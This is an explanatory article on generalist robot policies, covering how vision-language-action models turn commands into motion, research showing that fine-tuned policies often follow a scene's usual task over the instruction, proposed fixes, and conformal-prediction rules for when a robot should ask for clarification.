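# Specifying and overseeing the goals of generalist robot policies

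## How a generalist robot policy receives and carries out a goal

A generalist robot policy is a single neural network that controls a robot across many tasks, and often across several robot bodies, from commands in ordinary language. In robotics, a "policy" is any rule that maps sensor readings to the next movement. Parada (2026) notes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that most robots still follow movements that an engineer programmed in advance or a person controls remotely. With a generalist policy, a user instead types or speaks a sentence, and the network must determine whatever the sentence leaves out, such as which object to use, how to grip it, which route to take and how fast to move.

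A learned policy's goal is harder to locate than a programmed arm's, because nobody can read the policy the way an engineer reads a program to find out what the arm will do. The policy's response to a command depends on the recordings in its training data, any rewards used in training, rules in the text around the command, and the command itself, and these can conflict.

Most of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA starts as a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and answers in text. Engineers then train it further to output motor commands. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) treats the 2023 model RT-2 as the turning point. Its predecessor, RT-1, was a 35-million-parameter network trained on over 130,000 robot demonstrations. RT-2 used a 55-billion-parameter VLM, with robot movements treated as extra words in its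 vocabulary, and handled objects absent from the demonstrations far better than RT-1 did.

Two later VLAs appear often in the research. OpenVLA (2024) is an open model with 7 billion parameters, which its makers fine-tuned on 970,000 recorded episodes. Most published attacks and defences use it as their test case. π0.5 (2025), from Physical Intelligence, is a VLA for household work. Its code is public, but the company offers its newest models through a hosted service, which its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* announced in October 2026, so outside researchers know the older models best.

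### From the command to the motion

A policy given the command "put the cup on the shelf" also receives one or more camera images and, in many systems, the current position of the robot's joints. A visual encoder cuts each image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A tokenizer splits the sentence into word pieces, which also become vectors. A small adapter puts the image vectors into the same format as the word vectors, and the pretrained backbone, a large transformer, processes the whole sequence together. Any grounding happens at this stage, where the backbone has to link "cup" to the patches that show the cup and "shelf" to those that show the right shelf. It learns these links from pretraining on web images and text, and from later training on robot data.

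An action decoder, or action head, then turns the backbone's output into movement. With discrete action tokens, the designer divides the range of each motor command into bins, for example 256, and gives each bin an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model generates a movement one token at a time, as it does text. This reuses ordinary language-model methods, but the delay grows with the number of values each movement needs.

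Flow matching produces movements as continuous numbers. The decoder starts from random noise and, over several passes through the network, shifts it towards a plausible movement for the scene and the instruction. Different noise can lead to different movements, which helps when demonstrators solved a task in two ways. If half of them passed to the left of a vase and half to the right, a policy that averaged their routes would hit the vase.

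Some models use both. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe a VLA from Physical Intelligence with a 4-billion-parameter backbone and an 860-million-parameter flow-matching "action expert". They train the backbone to predict discrete action tokens and block the action expert's training signal from reaching the backbone, because the token objective is more stable.

A policy usually outputs a chunk, a short run of future movements, and the robot executes all or part of it before the policy processes another image. In *PAIR* (2026), for example, OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, executes chunks of eight steps. Within a chunk the robot moves open-loop, meaning that new camera images don't affect its movements. If somebody takes the cup away after the second step, the arm still completes the other six. Li and colleagues call this interval a visual "blind spot". Longer chunks make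 motion smoother and need less computing, but they also make the robot slower to react.

After each chunk of actions, the cameras supply new images and the cycle repeats with the same command, so the process as a whole is closed-loop. One complete run, from the command to success, failure or a time limit, is called a rollout.

### What the training objective leaves out

Engineers train most VLAs by imitation. People steer robots through tasks by remote control while a computer records the images, the joint positions and the motor commands, and an annotator attaches a sentence to each recording. Training then adjusts the network to

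maximise E[ log π(a | o, l) ]

Here o stands for the observations, l for the language label, a for the action that the demonstrator took, and π(a | o, l) for the probability that the policy gives to that action. E is the average over the demonstrations. A policy that gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69 at that moment; one that gives it 0.9 scores −0.11. (For a flow-matching decoder the objective is an approximate lower bound on this quantity.)

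The standard mathematical description of a robot task includes a reward function, which assigns a number to how good each action is in each state. The imitation objective does not use this function and measures only how closely the policy's behavior resembles the demonstrator's.

The formula has no term for harm or refusal. If a demonstrator carried a full cup over an open laptop, the policy scores best by taking the same route. A VLA outputs only motor commands, so the closest it can come to refusing is to stand still, and training makes that likely only where demonstrators stood still. The label also omits the reason for the command. Two people might give the same command to put a cup on the shelf, one to clear the table and the other to keep the cup away from a toddler. If the shelf is full, a low sideboard would be acceptable only to the person clearing the table.

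The backbone's pretraining text covers laptops and toddlers at length, but the imitation objective rewards the policy for using that knowledge only where it helps predict what demonstrators did.

Developers can put more of the goal into the input, so that people can state how to do a task as well as which task to do. Ai and colleagues replaced the bare command with a longer context: the next subtask in words ("open the fridge door"), pictures of how the scene should look a moment later, and labels for speed, for mistakes and for quality on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers can also use recordings of failures, because the labels mark them as failures, and an operator can request high quality and no mistakes at run time. The objective stays the same, though, and a quality score for a folded shirt does not measure danger.

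Another remedy is to add rewards or human preferences after imitation. Li and colleagues point out that collecting rewards from physical rollouts is expensive, and that a robot can do damage while it learns by trial and error.

### A planner above the policy

A VLA can do a fair amount by itself. Parada tells Apollo 2, a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 VLA (released on 30 July 2026), to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and sets it down in the bin.

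Jobs that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions need something to keep track of them, so developers put a planner above the VLA. The planner is a model that talks to people, splits the task into steps and calls the VLA as a tool. Google's planner is Gemini Robotics ER 2, which the company calls an embodied reasoning model. According to its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), it is a VLM based on Gemini 3.5 Flash that accepts text, images, video and audio. It outputs only text, so it cannot move a motor directly. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers declare a VLA or a navigation program as a tool and stream video into the planner while the robot works.

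For the cup, the planner might call the VLA with "pick up the blue cup", watch the video until the gripper holds the cup, call the VLA again with "place the cup on the middle shelf", check the result and repeat any step that failed. Judging when a step is finished is one of the hard parts. Hansen and Xu tested ER 2 on sorting video frames into five bands of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and it chose the right band 57.4% of the time. It was better at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. Such a planner can supervise a task, but it estimates progress only roughly. According to the model card, users should not rely on ER 2 in safety-critical work. Google has also tested it as a safety supervisor, for instance at stopping a robot when a person comes near.

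In this arrangement, the VLA receives the planner's words instead of the user's. If the user adds that the cup belonged to her grandmother, the remark affects the grip only if the planner turns it into something the VLA can use. The same is true of π0.7, where a high-level policy with the same architecture as the VLA writes the subtasks. A person can also take over the high-level policy's role and coach the robot aloud, step by step, as Ai and colleagues did to get a sweet potato into an air fryer. Such sessions can then be used to train the high-level policy.

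Google has since replaced the lower layer. On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a new VLA, the company's most capable so far. *刚被判“死刑”的具身模型，被谷歌救了？* (易, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Huxiu, reports that the new model raised success at picking up pastries with tongs from 5% to 100%, and that Apollo 2 robots sorted car parts at Mercedes plants in Germany and Hungary with 96% success. The robots at the plants still used two layers, with one model managing the workflow and another controlling the arms and hands. Google had not published the number of trials or how often people had to step in, so the 96% figure is weak evidence of how the robots would perform over a full working shift.

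### Predicting the scene as well as the action

A world-action model predicts future video together with actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) writes the model's target as a joint probability, p(o′, a | h, g), where o′ is the next observation, a the action, h the history so far and g the goal. Each training example carries more information than it would if the model predicted only actions, because an image contains far more numbers than a motor command. The model can also learn from video of people at work, even though such video contains no motor commands.

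Designers connect the predictions of future images and of movements in several ways. Some systems generate the images first and then work out which movements would produce them. Others, such as DreamZero, generate both in one network, as *ZimaBlue* (2026) explains. For oversight, it matters more whether the system still predicts outcomes at run time. *Physical AI* (2026) contrasts GR-1, which needs only its action output after training, with Cosmos Policy, which predicts the outcomes of candidate actions and uses them to choose. A person or another model could inspect a predicted outcome before the arm moves. The prediction steers the robot away from harm only if somebody adds a score that penalizes harmful outcomes.

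NVIDIA's open GR00T series now uses this design. GR00T 2 (The Robot Report, *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL*, 9 November 2026) was trained on about 403,000 hours of first-person human video and only 23,500 hours of remote-controlled robot data (易, *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, 2026). Docca (2026), writing for NVIDIA in *Practice Makes Precise*, reports that the model completed 40 of 50 new tasks at least once without any demonstration of them. Its average success rate on those tasks was only 40%, but rose to 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five.

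General-purpose models have meanwhile begun to control robots without a VLA. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 64.9% success over the 42 tasks of RoboDojo Sim, a simulated benchmark, ahead of most specialised robot models. The obstacle is how slowly these models run. On another benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% but took 18.56 seconds for each inference, while the fast version of GR00T 2 predicts an action in about 124 milliseconds, some 150 times quicker. A robot has far less than 18 seconds to correct its grip on a slipping cup, so there is good reason to expect the planner and the faster controller to remain separate for now.

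### Where people state a goal and where they can check it

People state the goal of such a system in four places:

- the demonstrations and the labels that annotators attach to them;
- rewards, where developers use them to train the policy further;
- system rules, which a developer writes into a model's instructions before any user speaks;
- the live command, with any subtask, goal picture or spoken correction that accompanies it.

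The places where a goal can be specified differ in how quickly anyone can change them. A user can rephrase a command in seconds, but undoing a habit learned from the demonstrations takes new data and more training. They also affect different parts of the system. π0.5 and its relatives were trained on short task descriptions, so a page of rules has a better chance of working in the planner's instructions than in the VLA's. Goals specified in different places can conflict. If every cup in the demonstrations went onto the table, the robot will often put a cup there even when the command says "shelf".

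Checks can come before, during or after the motion. Before the robot moves, a person or a model can examine the command, the plan or the first chunk of actions, and reject it or request clarification. During the motion, a filter can alter commands before they reach the motors, and a monitor can compare new images with what should be happening and call for help. A check that works by making the policy replan has to wait for the current chunk to end, so longer chunks can delay it more. Afterwards, a person or a model can judge from the video whether the task succeeded. This is too late to prevent damage, but the recording can be used in training with a label that marks the mistake.

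### The LIBERO tasks

Much of the evidence about how VLAs handle instructions comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks from 2023. The policy receives an instruction and images from a scene camera and a camera on the robot's wrist. At each step, it returns seven numbers that drive a simulated Franka Emika Panda arm (*Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026).

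Researchers mostly use four LIBERO suites of ten tasks each, and *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) describes what varies in each suite. LIBERO-Spatial rearranges the same objects, and LIBERO-Object swaps the objects within a fixed layout. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and layout the same and changes only the task, so the policy can identify the task only from the instruction. LIBERO-Long combines all these changes in tasks with several stages.

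*CoTinyVLA* (2026) follows the usual protocol of running each task 50 times, for 500 rollouts per suite. At a 95% success rate, the standard error is about one percentage point, so a one-point difference between two policies is weak evidence that one is better.

A bigger weakness is that researchers commonly train a policy on a suite's demonstrations and then test it on the same tasks. Two extensions from October 2025 change the test conditions. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) contains 10,030 altered tasks, with changes to the camera angle, the lighting, the wording of the instruction and four other factors. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) alters the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. Models that had scored above 90% on the standard tasks fell to 0.0% under its altered conditions. A high standard score is therefore good evidence that a policy can repeat its training tasks, but weak evidence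 that the instruction guides it.

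## Policies that follow the scene instead of the instruction

A policy can learn to ignore its instructions because of how people collect robot demonstrations. An operator usually sets up a scene, performs one task in it many times and attaches the same sentence to every recording. A policy trained on those recordings can learn what people normally do in that scene without using the sentence. Its scene prior is its tendency to repeat the usual task whatever the command.

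A policy with a strong scene prior can ignore live commands, which are the user's quickest means of control. The mistake is also harder to notice because a robot repeating its usual task looks competent.

### Why imitation does not require language

Suppose a laboratory records 50 demonstrations in each of two scenes. In the first, a mug and a bowl stand beside a shelf, and every demonstration carries the label "put the mug on the shelf". In the second, a sponge and a plate lie beside a sink, and every demonstration carries the label "put the sponge in the sink". To simplify the arithmetic, let the action be only the choice of object.

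A policy that uses both the image and the label can assign probability 1 to the demonstrator's choice every time, and so can a policy that sees only the image. Both would get the maximum score, log 1 = 0. When a user then asks for the bowl, the image-only policy will pick up the mug. The other policy might pick up the bowl, but nothing in training favored it over the image-only policy.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, put this in terms of information. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty, so H(l | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction l that remains after seeing the image v. The conditional mutual information I(a; l | v) is what the instruction reveals about the action a beyond what the image already reveals. It has a ceiling:

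I(a; l | v) = H(l | v) − H(l | a, v) ≤ H(l | v)

In the invented dataset each image fixes the label, so H(l | v) = 0 and the instruction adds no information. I(a; l | v) equals the margin by which the best policy with instructions beats the best policy without them on the imitation objective. If the 50 recordings in the mug scene were split evenly between the mug and the bowl, that margin would be 0.69 in that scene. With 40 for the mug and 10 for the bowl it would be 0.50, and with 49 and 1 it would be only 0.10, so a single exception barely increases the incentive to use the instruction.

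This shows only that training does not require the policy to use language. Two policies with the same score can still respond differently to a new command, and a backbone pretrained on web text might favor the instruction. But Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, point out that an instruction supplies a few dozen tokens while the images supply hundreds or thousands, which creates pressure to rely on the images instead.

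Lian and colleagues trained a VLA on images alone to test how well a policy can perform without instructions. On RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark of household tasks, it succeeded in 44.6% of runs across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same design with instructions. On LIBERO, the image-only policy scored 90.2% on the Spatial suite (compared with 97.8% with instructions), 99.6% on Object (98.8%) and 86.0% on Long (92.0%).

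On LIBERO-Goal, however, the image-only policy fell to 9.8%. That suite has ten tasks in one scene, so a policy without the command has about a one-in-ten chance of picking the right task. With instructions, the same architecture reached 97.4%, so it learns to use language when the demonstrations make language necessary.

### Changing the target and keeping the scene

A policy that can complete tasks without instructions might still follow a clear one. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Encoded but Not in Control* by changing one noun in the command. They used the ten scenes of LIBERO-Object, each with six grocery items, and commands such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". For example, they changed "ketchup" to "milk", another item in the scene, and left the objects, the robot's starting position and the rest of the sentence the same. Every replacement item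 was visible, within reach and in the training set.

The researchers ran two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. They also tested the VLAs on real robots in six scenes. For each run, they recorded which object the arm made a committed attempt to reach and whether it finished the task with that object.

| Setting | Model | Went for requested object | Went for old target | Finished the old task |
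|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| LIBERO-Object | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

An arm choosing at random among six objects would reach for the requested one about 17% of the time. Every policy did worse than that, including the two world-action models, despite their training on video prediction.

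Fang and colleagues found the same pattern with a wider range of commands. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, assigns 50 new but feasible tasks to LIBERO's scenes, some involving objects that had previously been only background. OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0.4% of runs and the scene's original task in 78.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%.

Some of that failure could come from difficulty handling unfamiliar objects. To separate the two causes, Fang and colleagues removed the old target from one group of scenes and gave the same commands again. Averaged over three models, the share of runs in which the gripper touched the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and the success rate doubled from 20% to 40%. The policies had therefore been failing at some tasks they could do because the old target was present.

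In *LIBERO-PRO*, the arm still fetched the salad dressing, by nearly the same path, when the command to fetch it was replaced with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx". With the bottle gone, the arm closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood, and with a can of alphabet soup in that spot, it took the soup. These are single examples without rates, so they show that the failure is possible but not how common it is.

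### What happens to the new instruction inside the network

Jiang and colleagues report some of the missing rates and show that the policies do react to words. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 completed the original task in 98.2% of runs with the original command, 96.6% with random nouns in place of the object names, and 64.9% with an unrelated sentence along the lines of "Please inspect the hollow volcano carefully". On LIBERO-Goal, the rates for the same three conditions were 98.0%, 81.5% and 11.7%. Strange wording can therefore disrupt a policy even when a sensible request for a different object fails to redirect it.

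Jiang and colleagues tested whether policies follow the scene because information about the new target is lost before it reaches the action decoder. At each layer, they averaged the internal vectors of the instruction's tokens and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the requested object from that average. Its accuracy on held-out examples was close to perfect, both before and after fine-tuning.

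The probe can pass this test easily because the tokens it reads include the object's name. The result rules out the simplest explanation, that the name disappears, but a network can hold the word "milk" without linking it to the carton in the image. Attention maps give some evidence of this failure to link words to objects. In one π0.5 example, the command changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce, which the arm then picked up.

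Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of input contributes to the action through attention. On LIBERO, instruction tokens supplied 25.6–27.9% of the total for π0.5, and images or robot state supplied more. The share was 9.7% on the real robot and about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. They consider these shares weak, which is fair for RoboTwin. But a quarter of the total is a lot for a few dozen tokens among hundreds. With that share, π0.5 still went for the right object 13.0% of the time, so how language influences the action seems to matter more than how strongly it does so.

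Fine-tuning also changed how the network represents instructions. In the base version of π0.5, the vectors for "milk" commands were close together regardless of the scene. After fine-tuning on LIBERO, the vectors in the middle layers grouped by scene instead. This shift is consistent with the policy following the scene instead of the instruction, but Jiang and colleagues did not intervene on these vectors and claim no causal link.

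### When a phrase triggers a memorized movement

Some policies fail in the opposite way. They respond to the words with a memorised movement that no longer suits the scene. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows this with a coffee-making task in which the robot must choose between two objects, one above the other. In training, the word "red" always went with a downward movement, but in the test the red object was on top. GR00T N1.6 had chosen correctly every time when the command used "top" or "bottom", but when the command used "red" or "blue" it chose correctly in only 5% of runs for each colour. Guessing would have given 50%, so the colour words must have been reliably steering the arm to the wrong place.

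Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, compared the two failures in six VLAs. They kept a LIBERO-Object scene unchanged but requested a different object. They chose tasks in which the scene's usual target, the requested object's position in its own demonstrations, and its current position were three different places. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA each went to the scene's usual target in all 100 runs, as a scene prior would predict. The π models mostly went to where the requested object had stood in its demonstrations. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, did so in 197 of 200 runs, and π0.5 did so in 157 of 200. π0.5 closed its gripper on the requested object in only 2 runs.

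The target-replacement figures are harder to interpret because the requested object always stands at one of two fixed places in LIBERO-Object's demonstrations. When Jiang and colleagues changed the instruction from the ketchup to the milk, the ketchup might have been standing exactly where the milk stood in training. An arm that went there could have been following the scene or the word "milk". The 86.5% figure is therefore strong evidence that π0.5 usually failed to go for the requested object, but weaker evidence of why.

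Zhang and colleagues then intervened inside π0.5, where an instruction can affect the movement by two routes. The action tokens can draw on the instruction directly, or they can get the object's location from image tokens that have taken in its name. The researchers moved the requested object and blocked each route in turn. The arm reached the object in 29 of 200 runs with both routes open, in 64 with the direct route blocked, and in none with the image route blocked. Because each block changed the behavior, this is causal evidence that π0.5 can locate the requested object, and that a memorized link between phrase and place often overrides that location. In the original scenes, the arm reached the object in 199 of 200 runs with the direct route blocked, so ordinary tests would never reveal the conflict.

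If phrases work partly as triggers, rewording a command should make policies fail more often even when its meaning stays the same. LIBERO-Para, a benchmark from March 2026, tests this. Its 4,092 test items reword the action (870 items), the object (259) or both (2,963), according to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested VLAs and world-action models on it without further training, and success rates ranged from 51.16% to 82.24%, a much wider spread than for the same models on the unaltered tasks.

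The models also ranked differently on paraphrase than on visual changes. Cosmos Policy came second for general robustness but fifth for paraphrase. LIBERO-Plus also tests rewording, but the two benchmarks build their rewordings differently, and *IndustrialVLA-Bench* cautions against treating either score as a measure of "language robustness" in general. A high score is ambiguous because a policy that ignores the command is perfectly robust to rewording. A paraphrase test therefore needs to be paired with a target-replacement test.

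A planner can ease the paraphrase problem by translating the user's request into phrases from the training labels. It helps much less with a scene prior, because the VLA may ignore the planner's instructions as readily as the user's.

### Changing the training objective

Lian and colleagues try to make the objective itself reward the use of language. Bayes' rule splits the policy into three parts:

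π(a | v, l) = p(a | v) · p(l | a, v) / p(l | v)

The first factor, p(a | v), is the scene prior. The ratio after it measures how much easier the instruction is to guess after seeing the action. When the scene already determines the instruction, the ratio is 1 and only the prior remains. The LangForce method adds a term that rewards a high ratio.

To do so, it inserts 64 learned tokens, called action queries, into the backbone's input and passes only their vectors to the action decoder. In this backbone a token can draw only on tokens that come before it. Queries placed after the instruction therefore take in the image and the instruction, while queries placed before it take in the image alone. Each training example passes through the network in both orders. With the queries last, the decoder learns the normal policy. With the queries first, it learns the scene prior, and the method keeps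 that training signal out of the backbone. The full loss, which training minimizes, is

0.7 · L(image and instruction) + 0.3 · L(image only) − 0.1 · R

where each L is the error of the predicted movement. R is the logarithm of the ratio, estimated from how well the backbone predicts the instruction's words with the help of the image-only queries, compared with the image alone. On the robot, only the normal order runs, so the method costs nothing extra at run time.

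This implementation does not fully match the derivation. The queries used to compute R depend only on the image, so they cannot contain anything about the instruction that the image lacks, and R cannot measure what the demonstrated action reveals about the instruction. Lian and colleagues also observed that their ordinary VLA lost the ability to write coherent text during robot training, while LangForce preserved it, so some of the benefit may come from continued practice at predicting words.

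On SimplerEnv, a simulated test for policies trained on real recordings, LangForce raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5%. Adding only the queries raised it to 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the new objective. On RoboCasa, success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. The most relevant test used a real arm and four kinds of vegetable, with 100 demonstrations of each in the same scene. LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 runs, compared with 71 for the ordinary version. However, success rates can rise through better grasping as well as better choices, and none of these tests asked for an object that conflicted with a scene's usual task.

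### Adding the instructions that nobody recorded

The information argument also suggests changing the data. If the same image appears with several instructions and several movements, H(l | v) rises above zero and the policy has to use the words. Recording such data by hand is slow, so Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, generate it from existing recordings:

1. They cut each recording into short segments with simple labels, such as "pick up the corn".
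2. At the boundary between two segments, they show the image to a VLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ask what else the robot could have done there. If it put the corn in the pot and a plate is also in view, the VLM might propose "put the corn on the plate", together with the simple command "move the corn to the plate".
3. A second policy, trained only to follow simple commands, generates the matching movement.
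4. They attach this movement to the recording as an alternative ending and train the VLA on the original and alternative endings together.

The method relies on simple commands being hard to ignore. "Turn left" goes with a left turn in every scene, so the second policy has no scene prior to fall back on. If c is the simple command, Glossop and colleagues show that

I(a; l | v) ≥ H(c | v) − H(c | l, v)

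The first term grows when an image comes with many different simple commands, and the second shrinks when each full instruction implies only one of them. The procedure produces both of these desired changes.

The 60,000 recordings in the Bridge dataset of real robot-arm demonstrations yielded 500,000 alternative instructions with accompanying movements. In 60 real trials per policy, the VLA trained on the enlarged data did no better than the ordinary VLA when the scene contained a single plausible target, but succeeded twice as often when other objects were present. The ordinary VLA tended to waver between objects, such as a pot and a cloth. In tests of a wheeled robot on 27 navigation commands in three places, the added data raised the success rate by 27 percentage points.

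Human judges rated about 70% of the generated alternative instructions as correct, and a common fault was an ending that would probably have caused a collision. The navigation policy still avoided obstacles well. But developers who use the method are adding endings that nobody has observed to the training data, so checking for dangerous ones would be a sensible extra step.

### Guidance against a vision-only prior

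Fang and colleagues leave the trained policy alone and correct its output. At each step they compute two chunks of movement, one with the instruction and one without, and exaggerate the difference:

a = a(without) + ω · [a(with) − a(without)]

Suppose a policy moves the gripper 10 cm to the left, towards the usual object, when given only the image, and 4 cm to the left when also given the instruction. The instruction shifts the movement 6 cm to the right. Multiplying that shift by ω = 1.5 makes it 9 cm, so the gripper moves only 1 cm to the left. With ω = 3, the shift is 18 cm and the gripper moves 8 cm to the right. Fang and colleagues used 1.5 for the π models and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which depends more on the scene. Larger values made the movements inaccurate.

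The prediction without the instruction can come from the same policy with an empty command, or from a separate policy trained only on images. On LIBERO-CF, π0.5 alone touched the requested object in 30.8% of runs and had a success rate of 13.2%. Using the empty-command prediction raised these rates to 40.5% and 16.8%, and using the separate policy raised them to 46.3% and 21.7%. On a real arm, the separate policy raised success by an average of 17.2 percentage points. Computing a chunk took about 130 milliseconds instead of 80, and the separate policy nearly doubled the memory needed.

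This guidance strengthens every effect of the instruction, including the memorized link between a phrase and a place. When Zhang and colleagues retested the first version on π0.5, success on the ordinary LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 87.7%. After they moved a can of alphabet soup, the robot reached it in 21 of 50 runs without guidance and only 5 of 50 with it. In most of the other guided runs, the robot went to the butter that now stood in the soup's old place.

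Their alternative measures the two routes separately. It amplifies the effect of the route through the image fivefold on top of its normal strength and subtracts the effect of the direct route. When objects in LIBERO-Object were moved, this raised π0.5's success from 16.6% to 40.8%, while its success on ordinary LIBERO fell only to 95.2%. They chose the two strengths using starting positions that also appear in the final test, so the gain may be slightly overstated. The method also failed for the BBQ sauce, whose name had no clear link to the bottle in the image, because guidance can only strengthen grounding that a policy already has.

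### Are narrow fine-tuning sets to blame?

Nearly all of these failures come from policies that researchers had fine-tuned on LIBERO or on a small set of their own recordings. A developer could fairly object that the narrow data caused the problem and that a broadly trained policy, used without fine-tuning, would follow instructions.

Several results support the objection. When Lian and colleagues trained on Bridge and Fractal, two large and varied sets of real demonstrations, the image-only policy had a training error of 0.13, against 0.08 for the policy with instructions. That reduction of more than a third suggests that language carried real information, although they call the two errors comparable. On SimplerEnv, the image-only policy almost never succeeded, while the policy with instructions succeeded 55.2% of the time.

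Adding a few demonstrations of other tasks also helps. Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 twenty demonstrations of a main task in each scene, then tested it on four competing tasks. Without demonstrations of the competing tasks, it succeeded in 3 of 40 trials. With one demonstration of each it succeeded in 8, and with two it succeeded in 22. Adding guidance raised those totals to 8, 20 and 30.

GR00T 2's partial success on new tasks and the spoken coaching of π0.7, both reported by their developers, also suggest that broadly trained models respond to language. But neither result shows how often such a model obeys a command that conflicts with a familiar task in the same scene.

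Other evidence shows that broad training data is not enough. Glossop and colleagues trained their ordinary VLA on all of Bridge, and it still wavered when several objects were plausible targets. Zhang and colleagues examined the base π models, before any LIBERO fine-tuning. When an object moved, attention from its name followed it in π0.5 but not in π0 or its variant π0-FAST, which had also been trained on broad robot data. Some of the damage therefore occurs during broad training, and how much seems to depend on the training recipe.

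The most direct test would be to replace the target for a broadly trained policy before fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues examined the internal vectors of such base models but ran robots only with fine-tuned ones.

The objection gives people who use these robots little reassurance, because fine-tuning on a few demonstrations is a normal way to teach a policy a new job. In their real-robot tests, Fang and colleagues started with a version of π0.5 trained on DROID, a large and varied collection of real demonstrations. They placed three identical cups in a row and fine-tuned the policy on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and one for each of the other two. When they then asked for the left cup, the gripper touched it in 20% of trials. When they asked for the right cup, the gripper touched it in 30%.

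## Acting, asking or stopping when a command is ambiguous

A policy that follows instructions faithfully can still do the wrong thing when an instruction leaves several actions open. If a user says "bring me the cup" and there are three cups on the counter, the instruction does not specify which one she means. If she asks for coffee, the robot can find the coffee but cannot observe her unstated preference about milk. If she asks for a wine glass from a high shelf, the request may be clear, but the robot may be unable to lift the glass down without dropping it.

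When a robot is unsure which cup the user means, it may be able to find out by looking again or asking a short question. Only the user can tell it which option they prefer. If the robot can't grip a glass reliably, the user's answers won't improve its grip, so it should stop or have someone guide the arm.

Robots don't need to ask about many open choices. In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) call an instruction ambiguous if some step of the plan allows several choices and a wrong one may have undesirable consequences. They built 1,000 ambiguous kitchen commands, each paired with a clear version. In 42%, the choice depends on personal preference, such as a glass or a ceramic mug, and they expect a good robot always to ask. In 42.5%, common sense is enough, since few people want a robot to ask whether it should wash the vegetables for a salad. The other 15.5% involve safety, such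 as which plate can go in the microwave, and asking is more acceptable there even when the answer is obvious.

A VLA outputs only movements, so the planner usually has to ask any clarifying questions. The ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark includes a test of this ability. In *Ask-to-Clarify*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to build one system that could both ask and act. They found that training on robot movements completely erased the model's ability to hold a dialogue, and they needed a two-stage training method to preserve it.

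The simplest approach is to let the model judge whether it is unsure, but models do this badly. In *CLARA* (2026), VLMs without specific guidance overestimated how well they understood vague commands. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) gave six open VLMs a list of possible causes for a robot's failure, with "cannot be determined" last. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type that the paper examined closely, the models chose that option 78–100% of the time. They chose it only 0–6% of the time when it came first, so their apparent caution was mostly a response to the order of the options.

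### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

Conformal prediction turns unreliable confidence into a rule for when to ask, by comparing it with the right answers on a set of calibration tasks. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced the method to language-model planners with a system called KnowNo:

1. A language model reads a text description of the scene and the command, and proposes four possible next steps. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
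2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives to each letter is its confidence in that option.
3. Before deployment, developers run these steps on n calibration tasks and label the right option in each. A task's nonconformity score is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means that the model considered the right answer unlikely.
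4. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th as the threshold, q. Here ε is the failure rate they will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. In a new task, the system keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

With 99 calibration tasks and ε = 0.15, the threshold is the 85th smallest score, because 100 × 0.85 = 85. If that score is 0.70, the system keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.30. Suppose a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter, and the user says "place the bowl in the microwave". If the model gives 0.50 to the plastic bowl and 0.38 to the metal one, both remain and the robot asks. If the user had said "the plastic bowl", the model might have given it 0.93, and the robot would have acted.

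The rule works because, if the new task comes from the same source as the 99 calibration tasks, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has an 85% chance of being among the lowest 85, and whenever it is, the right option passes the threshold.

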